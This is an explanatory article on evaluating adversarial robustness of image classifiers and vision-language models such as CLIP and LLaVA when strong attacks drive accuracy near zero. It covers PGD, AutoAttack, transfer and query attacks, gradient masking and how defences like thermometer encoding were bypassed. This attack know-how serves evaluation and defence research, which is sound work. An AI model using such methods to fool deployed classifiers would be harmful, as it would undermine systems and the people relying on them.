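# Measuring adversarial robustness when strong attacks push accuracy to near zero

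## What near-zero accuracy under attack means

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as cat, lorry or stop sign. A change too faint for a person to notice is often enough to turn a confident right answer into a confident wrong one. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the procedure that produces it an attack.

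Researchers usually score a model's robustness by limiting how much an image may change, running the strongest attack they have on a set of test images, and reporting the share that the model still classifies correctly. A score of 30% or 60% is informative, but many models score 0%, or something like 0.03%, and scores that low don't distinguish one weak model from another. Quite different situations can produce a score near zero, and telling them apart requires a few definitions.

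### Scores, norms and budgets

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. The classifier uses these numbers to compute one raw score per class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all classes, which leaves the order of the classes unchanged. Clean accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right with no attack.

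An attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image x. Without a limit on δ, the test would be meaningless, because the attacker could replace the image with a photograph of something else. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore ask evaluators to state a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For most of the scores below, the attacker wants any wrong answer, has full access to the model's parameters (a white-box attack), and must keep the perturbation within a budget ε.

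A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image, ℓ2 is the straight-line length of the change, ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and ℓ0 is the number of values changed. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, which is why budgets are often written as fractions of 255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.03, lets the attacker change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 levels. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, give 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 as the usual ℓ∞ budgets for CIFAR-10, and they knew of no published reason for these conventions.

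Write f(x) for the classifier's answer and y for the true class. Robust accuracy is then:

robust accuracy at ε = the share of test images for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because a perturbation of zero is always within the budget. It can also never rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget contains every perturbation that a smaller one allows. Both facts are useful for catching bad numbers.

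### One step of PGD

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the workhorse attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits Aleksander Madry and colleagues with popularising the term robust accuracy, which they used for accuracy under this attack. PGD needs a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. The attack starts at the original image, or at a random point within the budget, and repeats one update, which Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, write out in essentially this form:

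new x = Π( x + γ · sign(∇L(x, y)) )

The innermost part is the gradient ∇L(x, y), which has one entry for each of the 3,072 colour values. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The attack keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every colour value by the same step γ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection, Π, then takes any value that is more than ε from its original value and moves it back to exactly ε away. In practice, the attack also keeps each value within the valid range for an image.

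Su and Balogh's standard setting has a budget of 4/255, a step of 1/255 and ten steps. If the attack begins at the original image, a colour value starts at level 120, and its gradient stays positive for the first five steps, then the first four steps raise the value to 121, 122, 123 and 124. The fifth would raise it to 125, but the projection returns it to 124. If the gradient's sign flips later, the value starts moving down again.

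The attack keeps only the sign of each gradient entry because this maximises the approximate rise in the loss under an ℓ∞ limit. For a small change δ, that rise is approximately the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all the colour values, where gᵢ is the gradient entry for value i. Each δᵢ can be anything from −γ to +γ, independently of the others, so the sum is largest when every δᵢ has size γ and the same sign as gᵢ. The maximum is γ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. That sum has 3,072 terms for a CIFAR-10 picture and 150,528 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph, so changes that are individually invisible can add up to a large change in the logits.

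### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is defined over every perturbation within the budget, and nobody can try them all. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the share of images that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. An attack that fools the model on an image shows that the image is not robust, but when an attack fails, a perturbation that a better attack would have found may still exist.

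Accuracy under a single attack can greatly overstate a model's robustness. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about pictures. It processes pictures through CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. On VQAv2, a collection of questions about photographs, LLaVA with an undefended CLIP scored 75.46% on clean images. A hundred steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, lowered the score to 26.34% at a budget of 8/255. The researchers then used several reference answers for each question instead of one, and attacked the surviving images again at higher numerical precision. The score fell to 0. The model and budget were unchanged, so the 26.34% was entirely due to the weakness of the first attack.

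The same table contains evidence that the weaker attack missed the worst case. On TextVQA, where the questions concern text inside photographs, LLaVA's score under that attack was 6.2% at 4/255 and 6.52% at 8/255. The rise is small, but a true worst-case score cannot rise at all when the budget increases on the same images.

One attack may fail on an image that another succeeds on, so evaluators combine several and count an image as robust only if all of them fail. The standard combination is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020. It contains two versions of APGD with different losses (APGD-CE and APGD-DLR), an attack called FAB that looks for a small successful perturbation, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. Many models that had looked robust scored much lower under AutoAttack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their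 accuracy under it.

Even these scores depend on how strong an attack the evaluator runs. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and cut the attack from 100 steps to 40 to save computing time, and it estimates that its accuracies were about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's as a result. A discrepancy of half a point matters little for a model with 60% accuracy, but it is larger than any difference between two models that both score below 0.5%.

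### Undefended models at a standard budget

Accuracy most often falls to zero because someone has trained a classifier in the ordinary way, without accounting for attacks, and then tested it at the budget that the field uses for defended models. Salvatore and colleagues give a typical example, a WideResNet (a standard image-classification network) with 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255.

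They also propose a geometric explanation. To sample the set of images that a network confidently assigns to one class, they repeatedly started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave that class a probability above 0.9. Then they estimated how many independent directions the set extends in. The estimate for the WideResNet was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any picture, so a small change to the picture is enough to move it into the set. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher when the set extended in fewer directions. This correlation doesn't show which causes the other, but it is consistent with how easily attacks succeed on ordinary networks.

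Newer and larger models collapse in the same way. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, ran ten-step PGD on CLIP, used as a classifier, and on three versions of it that other groups had put through adversarial training, which means training on images attacked during the training itself. The figures are averages over 12 image collections, in per cent:

| Model | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
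|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, undefended | 66.52 | 3.40 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| TeCoA | 43.15 | 26.40 | 4.73 | 0.40 |
| PMG-AFT | 45.66 | 30.67 | 5.63 | 0.47 |
| FARE | 54.41 | 22.83 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that adversarial training had bought these models nothing. All four sit within half a percentage point of one another. At 1/255 the best of them is 27 points ahead of undefended CLIP. The difference between the models is real and large, and a test at 8/255 comes too late to pick it up. (Accuracy plotted against the budget, the accuracy curve, would show it.)

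### Defences that a stronger attack has broken

A model with a respectable published score can also fall to zero accuracy under a later attack. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that other researchers soon overturned the claims in most papers proposing a defence. The cause was often gradient masking, where a model's gradients become useless to the attack although successful perturbations still exist. The remedy is to test with an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence.

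Su and Balogh tested two defences for CLIP against both ordinary and adaptive attacks. Their own defence, ATAC, works on the embedding, the list of numbers into which CLIP converts a picture before comparing it with text. ATAC makes five flipped or rotated copies of the picture and measures how the embedding shifts from the original to each copy. If the shifts all point the same way, it treats the picture as attacked and pushes the embedding back. The other defence, TTC, adds a counter-perturbation to the picture. Under ordinary PGD at 4/255, averaged over six image collections, TTC kept 16.46% accuracy and ATAC kept 76.67%. Adaptive attacks at 4/255 reduced TTC to 1.28% and ATAC to 7.21%. TTC's accuracy fell to exactly 0 on pictures of pet breeds and of car models.

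When a stronger attack pushes a model's accuracy to near zero, it corrects an earlier figure that was too high. It does not show how easily the model breaks compared with other models at zero. Carlini and colleagues insist that later papers cite the corrected figure. For example, if a defence claimed 99% accuracy and a later attack reduced it to 80%, those papers should report 80%.

In its first results, ATAC scored 80.94% on attacked images and 60.20% on clean ones across 13 image datasets. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so 80.94% could not be ATAC's robust accuracy. Su and Balogh found that ordinary PGD pushes the embedding almost directly away from the true class, so the perturbation contains information about the right answer. ATAC recovers that direction and reverses it. When they stopped the attack at the first wrong answer, which leaves less of this information in the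 perturbation, ATAC's accuracy fell to 54.13% on the six datasets they used for this test.

The same caution applies to Malik, Aremu and colleagues' defence, ReACT-CLIP. They report 59.83% accuracy at 16/255, a budget at which undefended CLIP keeps 0.02%, but they built the perturbations against undefended CLIP without accounting for the defence. Accuracy also rises from 58.47% at 1/255 to 61.04% at 4/255. They sensibly explain that the defence detects strong perturbations more easily than weak ones, so it leaves more of the weak ones uncorrected. Still, the 59.83% was measured under one particular attack by someone unaware of the defence. Carlini and colleagues regard such a test as a bare minimum that provides almost no evidence about robustness to later attacks. The true robust accuracy at 16/255 could be anywhere from zero to 59.83%.

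### Budgets that bring the classes within reach of each other

If the budget is large enough, no classifier can do well, regardless of training. Take two test images, x and x′, that belong to different classes, and let d be the distance between them. Their midpoint, (x + x′)/2, is at distance d/2 from each. An attacker with a budget of at least d/2 can therefore turn either image into the midpoint. Any single label for the midpoint is wrong for at least one of the two original images, so the classifier cannot be robust on both.

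Risse and colleagues measured how close images of different classes come in several standard datasets, after removing duplicates and corrupted images. In the ℓ∞ norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the smallest distance was 0.88 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a dataset of German traffic signs. They concluded that accuracy and robustness start to conflict at the full distance, where one image can be turned into the other. Under the halfway argument, the conflict starts at half that distance: 0.44 for MNIST, 0.135 for CIFAR-10 and 0.035 for the traffic signs.

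The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about 0.03, less than a quarter of 0.135, so the WideResNet's zero accuracy isn't caused by classes lying too close together. These distances would allow a classifier to be both correct and robust on every one of those images. For traffic signs, 8/255 is just below the limit and 10/255 is above it. A budget that is easily small enough for one dataset can be nearly impossible for another, and you can't tell which from the budget alone.

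These figures may be too high, because Risse and colleagues used subsets (10,000 images for CIFAR-10), and adding more images can lower the smallest distance but not raise it. Passing the limit also forces very little loss of accuracy at first. One close pair forces an error on one image, and the rest of the test set may be unaffected. Conflicts multiply only as the budget grows further.

Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn any image solid grey, because no pixel value between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 from the middle. The classifier gives the grey image a single label, so only images of that class can be robust, and with ten equally common classes robust accuracy is at most 10%. A score near zero at this budget is somewhat reassuring, because it means the attack works. Su and Balogh ran PGD against ATAC at 127.5/255 (exactly 0.5) to show that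 a larger perturbation gives ATAC a clearer signal. ATAC scored 88.74% on average over six datasets, including 98.25% on CIFAR-10. Since robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't exceed 10% at this budget, 98.25% can't be a valid measurement of it, and the gap shows how far an attack can fall short.

### What a zero establishes

An accuracy of 0% under attack is more certain than any other score, because a stronger attack can't lower it. A measured accuracy of 40% is only an upper bound, and the true value could be 5%. At 0%, for every test image, either the evaluator has found a perturbation within the budget that fools the model, or the model misclassifies the unperturbed image. Anyone with the model can check these failures. Carlini and colleagues also judge that a model that fails against perturbations of limited size will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings, although withstanding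 such perturbations doesn't guarantee robustness there.

A measured accuracy of zero still carries sampling uncertainty. Suppose that none of 1,000 randomly drawn test images survives an attack. If a share p of all such images would survive it, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.003, so the 95% upper limit on the share that survives that attack is about 0.3%. True robust accuracy cannot be higher than that share, so the limit holds for it as well. The LLaVA experiment used 500 random images from each collection, so the limit for its zeros is about 0.6%. With 10,000 images it would be 0.03%. These limits assume that the test images are a representative sample of the images of interest, and each limit applies to only one budget in one norm.

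A model with zero robust accuracy is not necessarily worse than one with a higher score. A program that answers "cat" to every picture is right 10% of the time on a test set with ten equally common classes. No perturbation changes its answer, so its robust accuracy is also 10% at every perturbation budget. At a budget of 0.5, no classifier can do better. At 8/255, the program has higher robust accuracy than the WideResNet that classifies 94.78% of clean pictures correctly.

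Some real classifiers do worse under attack than a program that always answers "cat", which scores 10% on CIFAR-10 with or without an attack. Su and Balogh report CIFAR-10 results for undefended CLIP and its adversarially trained versions under ordinary PGD at 4/255. CLIP's accuracy falls from 85.12% on clean images to 0.43% under attack, and FARE's falls from 78.46% to 5.42%. TeCoA, with 65.15% clean accuracy, beats the program by less than two points under attack. Reporting clean accuracy next to robust accuracy, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, shows that the program is useless, because its clean accuracy is also only 10%. But reporting both numbers doesn't help distinguish two classifiers that are equally accurate on clean images and both at zero under attack.

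## Attack success rates and the cost of an attack

Many papers report the attack success rate instead of accuracy. This is the share of initially correct predictions that a specific attack turns wrong. Images that the model already misclassifies don't count, because they are wrong without an attack.

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer, and its success rate follows from clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Suppose a test set has N images. The model classifies M of them correctly at first, and R of those M are still correct after the attack. Clean accuracy is M/N. Accuracy under attack is R/N, because an image that starts out wrong counts as a failure. The attack has turned M − R correct answers into wrong ones, so:

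success rate = (M − R) / M = 1 − accuracy under attack / clean accuracy

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, use this formula to compare ways of training a classifier. One of their CIFAR-10 networks correctly classifies 78.87% of clean images and 62.37% under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The formula gives 1 − 62.37/78.87, or 20.92%, which matches their table.

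Dividing by clean accuracy can reverse a comparison between networks. Two of Wei and colleagues' networks have the same design but were trained on images made by different attacks. One scores 78.86% on clean images and 61.78% under AutoAttack, and the other scores 62.17% and 49.17%. The first network's accuracy under attack is 12.6 points higher, yet the attack success rate against it is slightly worse (21.66% against 20.91%). The program that answers "cat" to every picture has the best attack success rate of all, 0%.

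Dividing by clean accuracy doesn't help when accuracy under attack is near zero. A model with 90% clean accuracy and 0.9% accuracy under attack has an untargeted success rate of 1 − 0.9/90, or 99%. A model with 60% and 0.6% also has a rate of 99%. The rate is 100% exactly when accuracy under attack is zero, whatever the clean accuracy was. It therefore can't separate two models that are both at zero, and an evaluator has to change the attack to learn more.

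### Success rates for weaker attackers

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is the simplest weaker attack. It computes one gradient and moves every colour value by the whole budget ε in the direction that raises the loss, so it amounts to PGD with a single large step. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, ran it and many other attacks on eight CIFAR-10 classifiers. Two of the eight fell to 0.0% at 8/255 under BIM, a version of PGD that starts from the original image. One was an undefended ResNet-56, and the other was a small five-layer network with a defence called DeepDefense. Other attacks at the same budget still separated them. The success rates below come from applying the formula to the published accuracies, in per cent:

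| Attack | ResNet-56, accuracy | DeepDefense, accuracy | ResNet-56, success rate | DeepDefense, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 79.7 | – | – |
| BIM | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |
| FGSM | 21.6 | 9.2 | 76.7 | 88.5 |
| BIM, transferred | 70.3 | 58.8 | 24.1 | 26.2 |

(These rates are approximate, because a perturbation occasionally corrects a wrong answer, and Dong and colleagues' accuracies include such cases.)

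The undefended network is about 12 points ahead under FGSM. But it's hard to say which attacker would be limited to FGSM, since computing one gradient requires the model's parameters, and anyone who has those can compute twenty.

The transferred attack assumes a more plausible attacker, who can't see inside the target model or even send it test images. This attacker trains a substitute model on similar data and alters images to fool the substitute, hoping they will fool the target too. In the table, ResNet-56 is 11.5 points more accurate than DeepDefense under this attack, but it was already 12.9 points ahead on clean images. The attack's success rates on the two networks are only two points apart, so they provide very little evidence about which network is easier to fool.

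Transfer results also depend on the substitute. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) tested a defended classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The best published figure for its accuracy against transferred attacks was 66.6%. When they changed only the substitute, using a better model of their own to make the attack images, the classifier's accuracy dropped to 47.1%. A transferred attack can also be too weak to show differences in robustness between models. When Wei and colleagues transferred AutoAttack images to networks of two other designs, every target kept between 90% and 95% of its initially correct answers.

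An attacker between these extremes can send images to the model and read its scores, but has a limited number of queries, like someone using an online service that charges for each request or blocks heavy users. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) introduces an attack for this setting that can change only a few pixels, but by any amount. It starts by giving extreme colours to some randomly chosen pixels. It then repeatedly tries different pixels and colours, and keeps the new version only if it reduces the true class's lead over the next-highest-scoring class.

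Limited to 10,000 queries and to changing 50 of an image's 50,176 pixels, the Sparse-RS attack reduced the accuracy of two ordinary ImageNet networks, VGG and ResNet-50, to 1.8% and 4.2%. Success rates can therefore still be near 100% under a query limit. A tighter limit would separate the models' success rates more, but the results would then depend partly on the evaluator's choice of limit.

An evaluator can also give the attacker a harder goal. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts a wrong class that the attacker has chosen, so PGD lowers the loss for that class instead of raising the loss for the true one. Dong and colleagues divide targeted successes by all test images, not just those the model initially classified correctly. The formula above doesn't apply to targeted attacks, because an attacked image can end up in the true class, the chosen class or some other wrong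 class.

Targeted attacks are common on ImageNet because many of its classes are nearly alike. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give the example of a model labeling a German shepherd as a Doberman, which is hardly a meaningful failure. They add that a defender, however, has to show robustness to untargeted attacks, because a model that withstands targeted attacks may still fail under untargeted ones.

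Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, compared targeted and untargeted attacks on the same pictures at several resolutions. They measured the size of the perturbation in the ℓ2 norm, not the number of steps or queries. Forcing a chosen wrong class took only a slightly larger perturbation than causing any wrong class, and the difference shrank as the images grew. For large photographs, this suggests that targeted success reaches its ceiling at a perturbation budget only slightly above the one where untargeted success does, which would leave little extra room for telling models apart.

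### Ranking models by a weak attack

There is a reasonable case for comparing models with zero accuracy under a strong attack by how well they withstand a weaker one. If PGD fools both models on every image, an evaluator can weaken the attack until it starts to fail and the models' scores differ again. FGSM also takes very little compute. When the loss rises steadily in the direction of the gradient, a model that survives FGSM's single large step more often probably needs larger perturbations to fail. The ResNet-56 and DeepDefense results fit this. The smallest successful perturbation BIM found had a median size of 0.002 for ResNet-56 and 0.001 for DeepDefense, so DeepDefense is the weaker model under both BIM and FGSM.

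The argument depends on the gradient being useful to an attacker, and gradient masking breaks that assumption. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a large machine-learning conference. The defences' developers had claimed robustness to white-box attacks but had not proved it mathematically. Seven of the defences relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. The researchers broke six of those seven completely and the other partially.

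One of the seven, thermometer encoding, shows how masking works. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, like the column of a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Raising the value to 0.69 gives the same row, so the model's output doesn't change and the gradient is zero. The row changes only when the value passes 0.70. An attack that relies on the gradient therefore has no direction to follow, although a slightly larger change to the colour may be enough to alter the answer.

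Athalye and colleagues got around this by using the real encoding to compute the model's output and replacing it with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but it points the attack in a useful direction. At a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), the new attack reduced accuracy to 0%, whereas the defence's inventors had measured 50% with their attack.

Combined with adversarial training, thermometer encoding kept 80% accuracy under its inventors' attack, but Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%. The encoding therefore made the model easier to break, although results from the weaker attack would place it well above ordinary adversarial training.

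Misleading gradients are particularly likely to make one-step attacks fail. Stochastic activation pruning is a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network on each run. Its inventors tested it with a single gradient step, but a gradient from one run may not point in the right direction for the next. When Athalye and colleagues took many steps and combined the gradients of ten runs at each one, accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031 fell to 0%.

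Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a model may be masking its gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds successful perturbations where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

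Thermometer encoding with adversarial training showed one of these signs. Attack images transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the inventors' white-box attack left it at 80%. Weak attacks are useful for this check even if nobody uses them for ranking. But a model that shows none of the signs may still be masking its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that add random noise inside the network and concluded that the five signs don't cover every case.

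Gradient masking can make a weak attack miss many of a model's failures, even when a strong attack reduces the model's accuracy to zero. Ranking models by weak-attack success can therefore put a model first because its gradients are of little use to the attack.

### The case of adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) is a good test of such rankings because several groups attacked it with different numbers of steps. Kannan and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss that grew with the squared difference between the logits for each clean image and the logits for its attacked version. The penalty was meant to make the network treat the two versions as the same picture.

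They then tested the network on ImageNet with targeted attacks of at most ten steps, at budgets up to 16/255. An ordinary network kept 0.7% accuracy, and one trained with their version of adversarial training kept 3.9%. ALP kept 27.9%, which looked like a breakthrough when the other models were close to zero.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of steps in the released test code from 20 to 100 lowered the model's accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. With perturbations of up to 16/255, the targeted attack made the model predict the chosen wrong class for 98.6% of images and left 0.6% correct, so the remaining 0.8% went to other wrong classes. The untargeted attack left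 0.1% correct. Even the targeted success rate was so close to 100% that it would barely have helped to rank this model against another weak one.

Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released model but replied that their 27.9% came from different, unreleased models. The re-evaluation therefore doesn't directly refute that number, but it shows that a model trained with this method can withstand a short attack and still have almost no robustness to a longer one.

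Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran a broader comparison that included two methods Kannan and colleagues had proposed alongside ALP, both of which need less computation. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two random clean images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. The table gives accuracy in per cent under targeted PGD at 16/255 on 1,000 images from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The stronger attack took 400 steps from each of 100 random starting points, and an image counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly in all 100 runs.

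| Model | 10 steps, 1 start | 400 steps, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Clean logit pairing | 12.2 | 0.7 |
| Logit squeezing | 12.8 | 0.8 |
| ALP, trained from scratch | 17.2 | 0.8 |
| ALP, released model | 31.8 | 3.6 |
| Adversarial training | 25.5 | 16.3 |

A weak attack is supposed to separate models like the first four, which differ by at most four images in a thousand under the strong attack. The ten-step attack spreads them over 13 points, with ALP far ahead of the undefended network, but the strong attack gives almost no support for that order. The last two rows show a more serious problem, because the weak attack ranks the models in the wrong order. The released ALP model beats adversarial training by six points after ten steps but trails it by nearly 13 under the strong attack.

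Query-based attacks can also rank defenses wrongly. SPSA sends slightly altered copies of an image to the model and estimates the gradient from the changes in the model's scores. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, Mosbach and colleagues measured 13.6% accuracy for logit squeezing and 11.8% for adversarial training under SPSA, but 1.7% and 6.7% under strong PGD. SPSA didn't correct the ranking, even though it doesn't use the model's parameters, because its estimated gradient describes the same uneven loss as the real one.

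ALP may have some value in combination with adversarial training. When half the training images were attacked, adding ALP raised accuracy under the strong attack from 9.4% to 13.5% on Tiny ImageNet and from 7.3% to 10.5% on CIFAR-10. When all of them were attacked, adding ALP raised accuracy by 0.2 points on Tiny ImageNet and lowered it slightly on CIFAR-10. Mosbach and colleagues couldn't tell whether the gains reflected real robustness or a loss surface that remained difficult for their attack.

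### Counting steps and queries

An evaluator can let an attack run and record how much work each success takes, rather than stopping it early and counting successes. The natural unit of work is the gradient step for a white-box attack and the query for a black-box attack. Dong and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of steps or queries, with the perturbation budget fixed at 8/255 for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. If one model's accuracy reaches zero after 100 steps and another's after 10, they call the first more resistant to that attack, while noting that both have a worst-case accuracy of zero.

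Athalye and colleagues had argued the year before that such differences don't count as robustness. If fooling one model takes a second and fooling an equally robust one takes ten seconds, they wrote, the robustness has not increased. The two positions are compatible, because resistance to a particular attack is a narrower claim than robustness. For example, Engstrom and colleagues found that their attack generally needed more steps on the ALP network than on an ordinary one, but it reduced both networks to roughly 0% accuracy at a perturbation size of 16/255.

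Whether the extra work matters depends on the attacker. Someone with a copy of the model will hardly notice 90 more gradient steps, but someone whose account gets blocked after 1,000 queries would care a great deal about an attack that needs 5,000. Even then, what matters is the least work that any available attack requires. An experiment measures the work required by the attack the evaluator ran, which is only an upper bound on that figure.

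Attacks can differ widely in their success rates. Croce and colleagues ran four black-box attacks on the same VGG network, each limited to 50 pixels and 10,000 queries. The network's error rate, including images it misclassified before any attack, was 30.3%, 49.6% and 61.4% under three of the attacks and 98.2% under the fourth, Sparse-RS. An evaluator who ran only the weakest attack would have concluded that most images were safe within these limits.

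Sparse-RS also beat a white-box version of PGD, which reached 87.0%. This is one of the five signs of masked gradients, but VGG is an ordinary network with no defence that could mask them. Croce and colleagues attribute PGD's weakness to the pixel limit. The attack must choose which 50 pixels to change, and small continuous adjustments are poorly suited to making a yes-or-no decision for each pixel. An attack's cost can therefore be high because the attack is poorly suited to the kind of perturbation it may make.

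Randomness in the model can also make attacks harder. One of Dong and colleagues' eight classifiers adds random noise inside the network and averages several answers. Its accuracy was 86.1% on clean images and 79.7% against NES, an attack that estimates gradients from queries, with up to 20,000 queries per image. Another query attack, which doesn't estimate gradients, reduced accuracy to 48.6%. Dong and colleagues think that the random answers make the gradient estimates unreliable. White-box BIM reduced accuracy to 23.5%, so adversarial perturbations clearly existed for most of the images on which NES failed.

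An attack's success can also depend on its random starting point. Mosbach and colleagues attacked individual handwritten digits from 10,000 random starting points and found that, for some digits, PGD succeeded only from certain ones. If one start in a thousand works and each run takes 200 steps, PGD needs about 200,000 steps on average, while an attack that chooses its starting points better might need a few hundred.

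Averaging the number of queries over successful attacks only can make a more robust model look easier to fool, because the average leaves out images on which the attack never succeeds. Suppose two models are each tested on 100 images, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. On both models, the attack succeeds on 90 images after 10 queries each. On the other ten images, it never succeeds against model A, but it succeeds after 5,000 queries each against model B. The average is then 10 queries for A and 509 for B, even though A withstands more attacks.

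This problem did not arise in one test of Sparse-RS, where the attack could change 150 pixels and fooled VGG on every image the model had initially classified correctly. The median was 25 queries, but a minority of images took far more, which raised the average to 171. When some images survive, the evaluator can count each as needing more queries than the limit and report the median, which remains well defined as long as the attack succeeds on more than half the images.

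## The smallest perturbation that succeeds

Two classifiers can both have zero accuracy under perturbations of up to 8/255, even if one fails on every image at 1/255 and the other withstands perturbations of up to 6/255. An evaluator can tell them apart by measuring the smallest perturbation that makes each classifier wrong on each image.

### From distances to the accuracy curve

The minimal distance of an image x with true class y is the size of the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong answer:

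d(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which f(x + δ) ≠ y

The altered image must still have valid pixel values, and the distance is zero if the classifier already gets x wrong. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, whether or not that answer was right. The two definitions agree on every image the classifier initially gets right.

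An image survives every perturbation of size ε or less exactly when its distance is greater than ε. The distances of a test set therefore give robust accuracy at every budget:

robust accuracy at ε = the share of test images for which d(x) > ε

The accuracy curve shows, for each ε, the fraction of images whose smallest successful perturbation is larger than ε. Suppose five images have smallest perturbations of 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 3, in units of 1/255. Accuracy without an attack is 80%, because the classifier already gets the first image wrong. It drops to 60% at 0.5/255, 20% at 1/255 and zero at 3/255, so a test only at 8/255 would give zero accuracy without showing where the drops occurred.

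The curve can also fall all at once. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) constructs a set of points that all lie at the same ℓ2 distance from a simple classifier's decision boundary. Accuracy stays near 100% up to that distance and then drops straight to zero. Real images are less uniform, and *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports that their distances from the boundary can vary widely within one dataset.

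The area under the accuracy curve equals the average distance. Each of the N images adds 1/N to the height of the curve until the budget reaches that image's distance d(x), so it contributes d(x)/N to the area. For the five images above, both are 1.1/255. The curve also shows the median distance, which is the budget at which half of the test images have failed.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, give a real example of models that differ only in their distances. They attacked 1,000 images on each of 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, and three scored 0.0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The areas under their curves were 1.3%, 10.3% and 13.5% of a common reference area. The smallest perturbations the attacks found were therefore about ten times as large, on average, for the third classifier as for the first. The third classifier's developers had trained it against changes to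 a few pixels, and its average distance in the ℓ0 norm was the largest of all 20.

Ngnawé and colleagues caution that distances may not be meaningful for models with zero robust accuracy. They want to identify the vulnerable images, and in such models every image is close to failing. Distances are still useful for comparing two models, unless they are too small to matter in practice. Dong and colleagues found median distances of only about half of 1/255 for ResNet-56 and a quarter of 1/255 for DeepDefense. Ordinary image files can't store changes that small, so the difference between these two networks matters only to an attacker who can feed numbers directly into the model.

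### Searching over budgets

PGD and other fixed-budget attacks make the classifier as wrong as they can within the budget. Their objective doesn't favour images closer to the original, so they don't return the minimal distance. In one example from *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, minimising the loss for a wrong label under a distance limit produced an image at distance 0.494, although a successful one existed at 0.178.

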